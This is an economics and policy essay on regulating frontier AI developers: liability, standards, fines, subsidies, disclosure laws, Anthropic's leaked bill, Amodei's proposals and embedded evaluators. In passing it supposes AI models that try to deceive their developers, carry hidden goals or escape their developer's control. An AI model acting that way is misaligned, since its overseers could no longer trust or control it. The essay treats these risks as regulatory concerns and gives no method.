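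Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) shows that using both regulation and liability is generally best, because regulators lack perfect information and companies sometimes escape paying for harm. In the hospital example, a regulator could require the developer to scan its agent's code, since it can easily check whether the developer did so. Strict liability could then give the developer a reason to train the agent better, which is hard for a regulator to check. This works only if the developer still has to pay damages when it has obeyed the rule.

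### How each tool changes the firm's return

In the first worked example, a $1 million measure avoided $2 million of expected losses, but the firm would have borne only $0.4 million of those losses, so it lost $0.6 million by buying the measure. The table shows what each tool would have to do for the firm to break even.

| Tool | What would make the measure pay |
|---|---|
| Minimum standard | An expected fine of $0.6 million a year for not having the measure |
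| Fines for accidents | An increase in the firm's share of the loss from 20% to 50% |
| Subsidy or tax credit | The government pays 60% of the cost |
| Public disclosure | $0.6 million a year in extra profit from customers who can now see which firms are safe |
| Permitted cooperation | At least three similar firms share the cost of a measure that protects all of them |

The less likely inspectors are to catch a firm, the larger the fine has to be. If they would catch only 1% of the firms that lack the measure, the fine would have to be $60 million. Most workplaces rarely see an inspector, but there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could keep staff at each one.

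Subsidies are harder to target. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made OpenAI's models safer and easier to sell, so a tax credit for such work would have paid OpenAI for something it already had good reason to do. A credit would also encourage developers to relabel ordinary product work as safety research. The best projects to subsidize are those whose results mostly help others, such as research on controlling models that may be trying to deceive their developers.

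A government could also tax developers for the harm it expects them to cause. Shavell's *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) argues that liability should come first, because a court can wait to see how much harm occurs, while a tax official has to predict it. In Shavell's model, a tax should cover only harm that nobody would sue over.

Cooperation between companies costs the government little, but competition law can make them afraid to try it. Sharing research on jailbreaks is fairly safe, but an agreement on how quickly to release better models is riskier for customers because it could also reduce competition and keep prices high.

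### Standards, fines and subsidies in Tsoy's model

Tsoy also examines how several of these policies would affect a developer and the competing deployers that use its model. In the earlier example, each of five deployers stopped when its effective amount of safety data reached 400. By Tsoy's formulas, the government could raise that amount to 635 by requiring it, by imposing fines that double what each accident costs a deployer, or by paying half the cost of the deployers' safety data.

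| Policy | Effective safety data | Change in industry profit, per deployer | Public money, per deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | 635 | −$1,600 | Enforcement costs only |
| Fines for accidents | 635 | −$4,400 | +$5,400 |
| Subsidy | 635 | +$1,000 | −$2,900 |

Industry profit here includes the developer's profit. Fines and subsidies lead to the same level of safety here because a deployer compares the cost of an accident with the cost of preventing it, and doubling the cost of an accident has the same effect as halving the cost of prevention. Fines cost the industry more than a standard does because deployers still pay fines for the accidents that happen after they take more care.

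Because the subsidy lets deployers collect data more cheaply, the developer gains less by collecting it for them and cuts its own safety data from 10,000 points to 2,500. The deployers make up the difference, partly at public expense.

Suppose an auditor required the developer to collect 40,000 data points, the amount that would be best for the industry. The deployers' profit would rise by $2,500 and the developer's would fall by $1,250, so industry profit would rise by $1,250. The products would be safer only if the audit required more than the deployers would have aimed for themselves.

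Tsoy warns that very strict rules could drive the developer out of the market or deter deployers from using AI. The model also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophes.

### How a weak rule can backfire

In Tsoy's model, a standard that requires less than deployers already do has no effect. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a weak standard that applies only to deployers can make the product less safe than no standard at all.

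Suppose one developer and one deployer share revenue equally. Each point of safety adds $10,000 to revenue, and a company that adds x points pays $100 × x². The developer works on the model first, then the deployer improves it. The table uses the formulas from Laufer and colleagues.

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
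| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | $187,500 | $187,500 |
| Deployer's product must reach 49 | 0 | 49 | 49 | $245,000 | $4,900 |
| Developer's model must reach 50 and deployer's product 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

Without a rule, each company stops at 25 points, because the next point would cost more than the $5,000 it would bring in. If the law requires the finished product to reach 49, the developer can leave all the work to the deployer. The developer saves $62,500 and loses only $5,000 in revenue, because the product reaches 49 points instead of 50. The deployer still makes a small profit, so it does the work. A standard of 40 would be worse, because the product would reach only 40.

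The last row shows why companies might want regulation. Both would earn more if they both did twice as much, but neither can rely on the other to do so. Once the developer had added 50 points, the deployer would do best by adding only 25. A rule that binds both solves this problem, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

The two models differ mainly in how a deployer responds when the developer neglects safety. Tsoy's deployer aims for a fixed total, so it makes up for whatever the developer leaves undone, with or without a rule. In the other model, the deployer adds 25 points regardless of what the developer does. A developer that did less would normally share the revenue from a less safe and less valuable product, but the weak rule protects it from most of that loss.

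The timing of the deal also differs. Laufer and colleagues assume that the companies agree on their shares of revenue before the developer starts work, while Tsoy assumes they negotiate afterwards, when a deployer can offer less for a model that needs more work.

Tsoy's version seems more realistic for errors that deployers can fix themselves, such as a travel chatbot's bad advice about refunds. It is less convincing for dangerous knowledge or hidden goals, which a deployer would struggle to remove from someone else's model. For those problems, a rule that applied only to deployers would be a poor choice even if it didn't backfire.

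### Laws already passed

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Fines this small can't make a developer pay for expensive tests. If the laws work, it will be because customers, staff and journalists read what the companies publish. OSHA's press releases made nearby workplaces safer, but only where unions were strong. AI researchers also have bargaining power, so disclosure may work better on developers than on most employers.

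The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, as large as the fine that made testing worthwhile in the example above. A regulator would still have to be willing to impose it.

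The Act also sets rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire. In July 2026 the EU postponed these rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but it puts those that spent money on complying early at a disadvantage to those that waited.

### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's principles

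In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main provisions:

- Outside evaluators would check developers' models and report any imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.
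- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The cause would have to be a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model.
- The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

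Safety advocates compared Anthropic's bill unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) objects that evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, who expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome audits available".

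That is a serious flaw, because a demanding auditor can cost a developer far more than its fee. If one auditor would delay a launch by two weeks and another would not, a developer interested only in profit would choose the second even if it charged more. Cyber insurers similarly competed for customers by demanding little of them.

The word "imminent" may be a bigger problem. A 0.1% yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $10 billion a year, but a court might reasonably decide that a disaster that unlikely is not imminent. The government would then be unable to regulate the kind of risk for which regulation is most useful.

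The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the bill doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Anthropic has some reason to want a court involved after its disputes with the government over export controls and the supply-chain designation. Hashim thinks the company wrote the bill to protect itself, but credits it with good provisions on security and on models that escape. A company spokesperson said the draft included "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthropic later said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

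Amodei's proposals six weeks later were considerably tougher. According to Stanton, he called for five things:

1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government, or outside organisations it licensed, would test every frontier model for risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use.
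3. Every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a new model could help build the next one.
5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The second proposal addresses two of the main complaints about the leaked bill by including licensed testers and a power to block models through what Amodei calls a "well-defined administrative process". It would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, which matters because a model can escape before any customer uses it.

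Any such law would have to get past President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but the public affairs professor Steven Cohen told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything they pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the threat of a veto because it could force Congress to settle for light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. But the light rules most likely to become law are about disclosure, and Amodei no longer considers those enough.

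### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have already adopted a voluntary version of the third proposal. In October 2026, Anthropic said that six staff of the evaluator METR had access much like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, says Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

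OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A delay could make a warning about a model much less useful if the model goes on sale first.

METR has published an estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving, which outsiders could hardly have worked out any other way. But Anthropic may not have minded, since investors may have liked the estimate. A report that reduced the company's sales would be a better test of whether METR can publish findings Anthropic dislikes.

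Embedded evaluators may understand a developer better than a visiting inspector could, but they have less power. Californian inspectors could order an employer to fix a hazard, and the employer couldn't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave. An evaluator that depends on an invitation has some reason to soften its criticism, and a careless developer can choose not to invite one. Amodei says a White House accord has recommended similar steps across the industry, but a recommendation still leaves developers free to refuse.

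### What compliance costs, and who can afford it

Fixed costs favour large companies. In 2021, the European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that setting up a quality management system would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000. For a start-up that takes in €1 million a year, €330,000 is a third of revenue. For Anthropic, it is less than 0.001%. The estimate covers products such as recruitment software, so it is a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model.

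Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as SB 53 does by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. However, a revenue threshold could exempt a small company that trains a dangerous model.

Waiting for approval could cost a developer far more than the tests. If all of Anthropic's growth depended on new models, a two-week review before each launch would reduce its revenue by about $0.9 billion in a quarter like Q3 2026. The loss should be smaller if the same review also delays competitors, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. A developer can therefore lose less money under a common rule than by taking the same precaution alone.

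### Mistakes, outdated rules and foreign rivals

A regulator that knows less than the developer may require a test that doesn't improve safety, or block a model that would have been safe. Blocking a safe model harms the patients and businesses that would have used it, and they are less likely to complain than the victims of an accident because they may never know what they missed. Embedded evaluators and incident reports would help officials learn what developers know, which is a good reason to introduce them before stricter rules.

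Rules can also go out of date before they take effect. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes legislators as very slow compared with AI. In four years, he writes, AI went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Laufer and colleagues note that some laws identify the models they cover by the amount of computing used to train them. As training becomes more efficient, an equally dangerous model could fall below the threshold.

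One remedy is for Congress to set the goal and let an agency update the tests. Anthropic's leaked bill would instead have given the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, while overriding the states that might have acted in its place. An agency with more discretion could respond faster, but it could also use that discretion against a company the president disliked, which is presumably what Anthropic feared.

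Foreign developers might not obey the rules. Amodei proposes combining regulation at home with limits on China's access to advanced chips and foreign data centres, and better protection against model theft. The Associated Press reports that he estimates American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A rule that slowed American developers by three months would use up between a quarter and half of that lead if Chinese developers continued at the same pace. A slowdown of several years would put Chinese developers ahead unless China agreed to slow down too.
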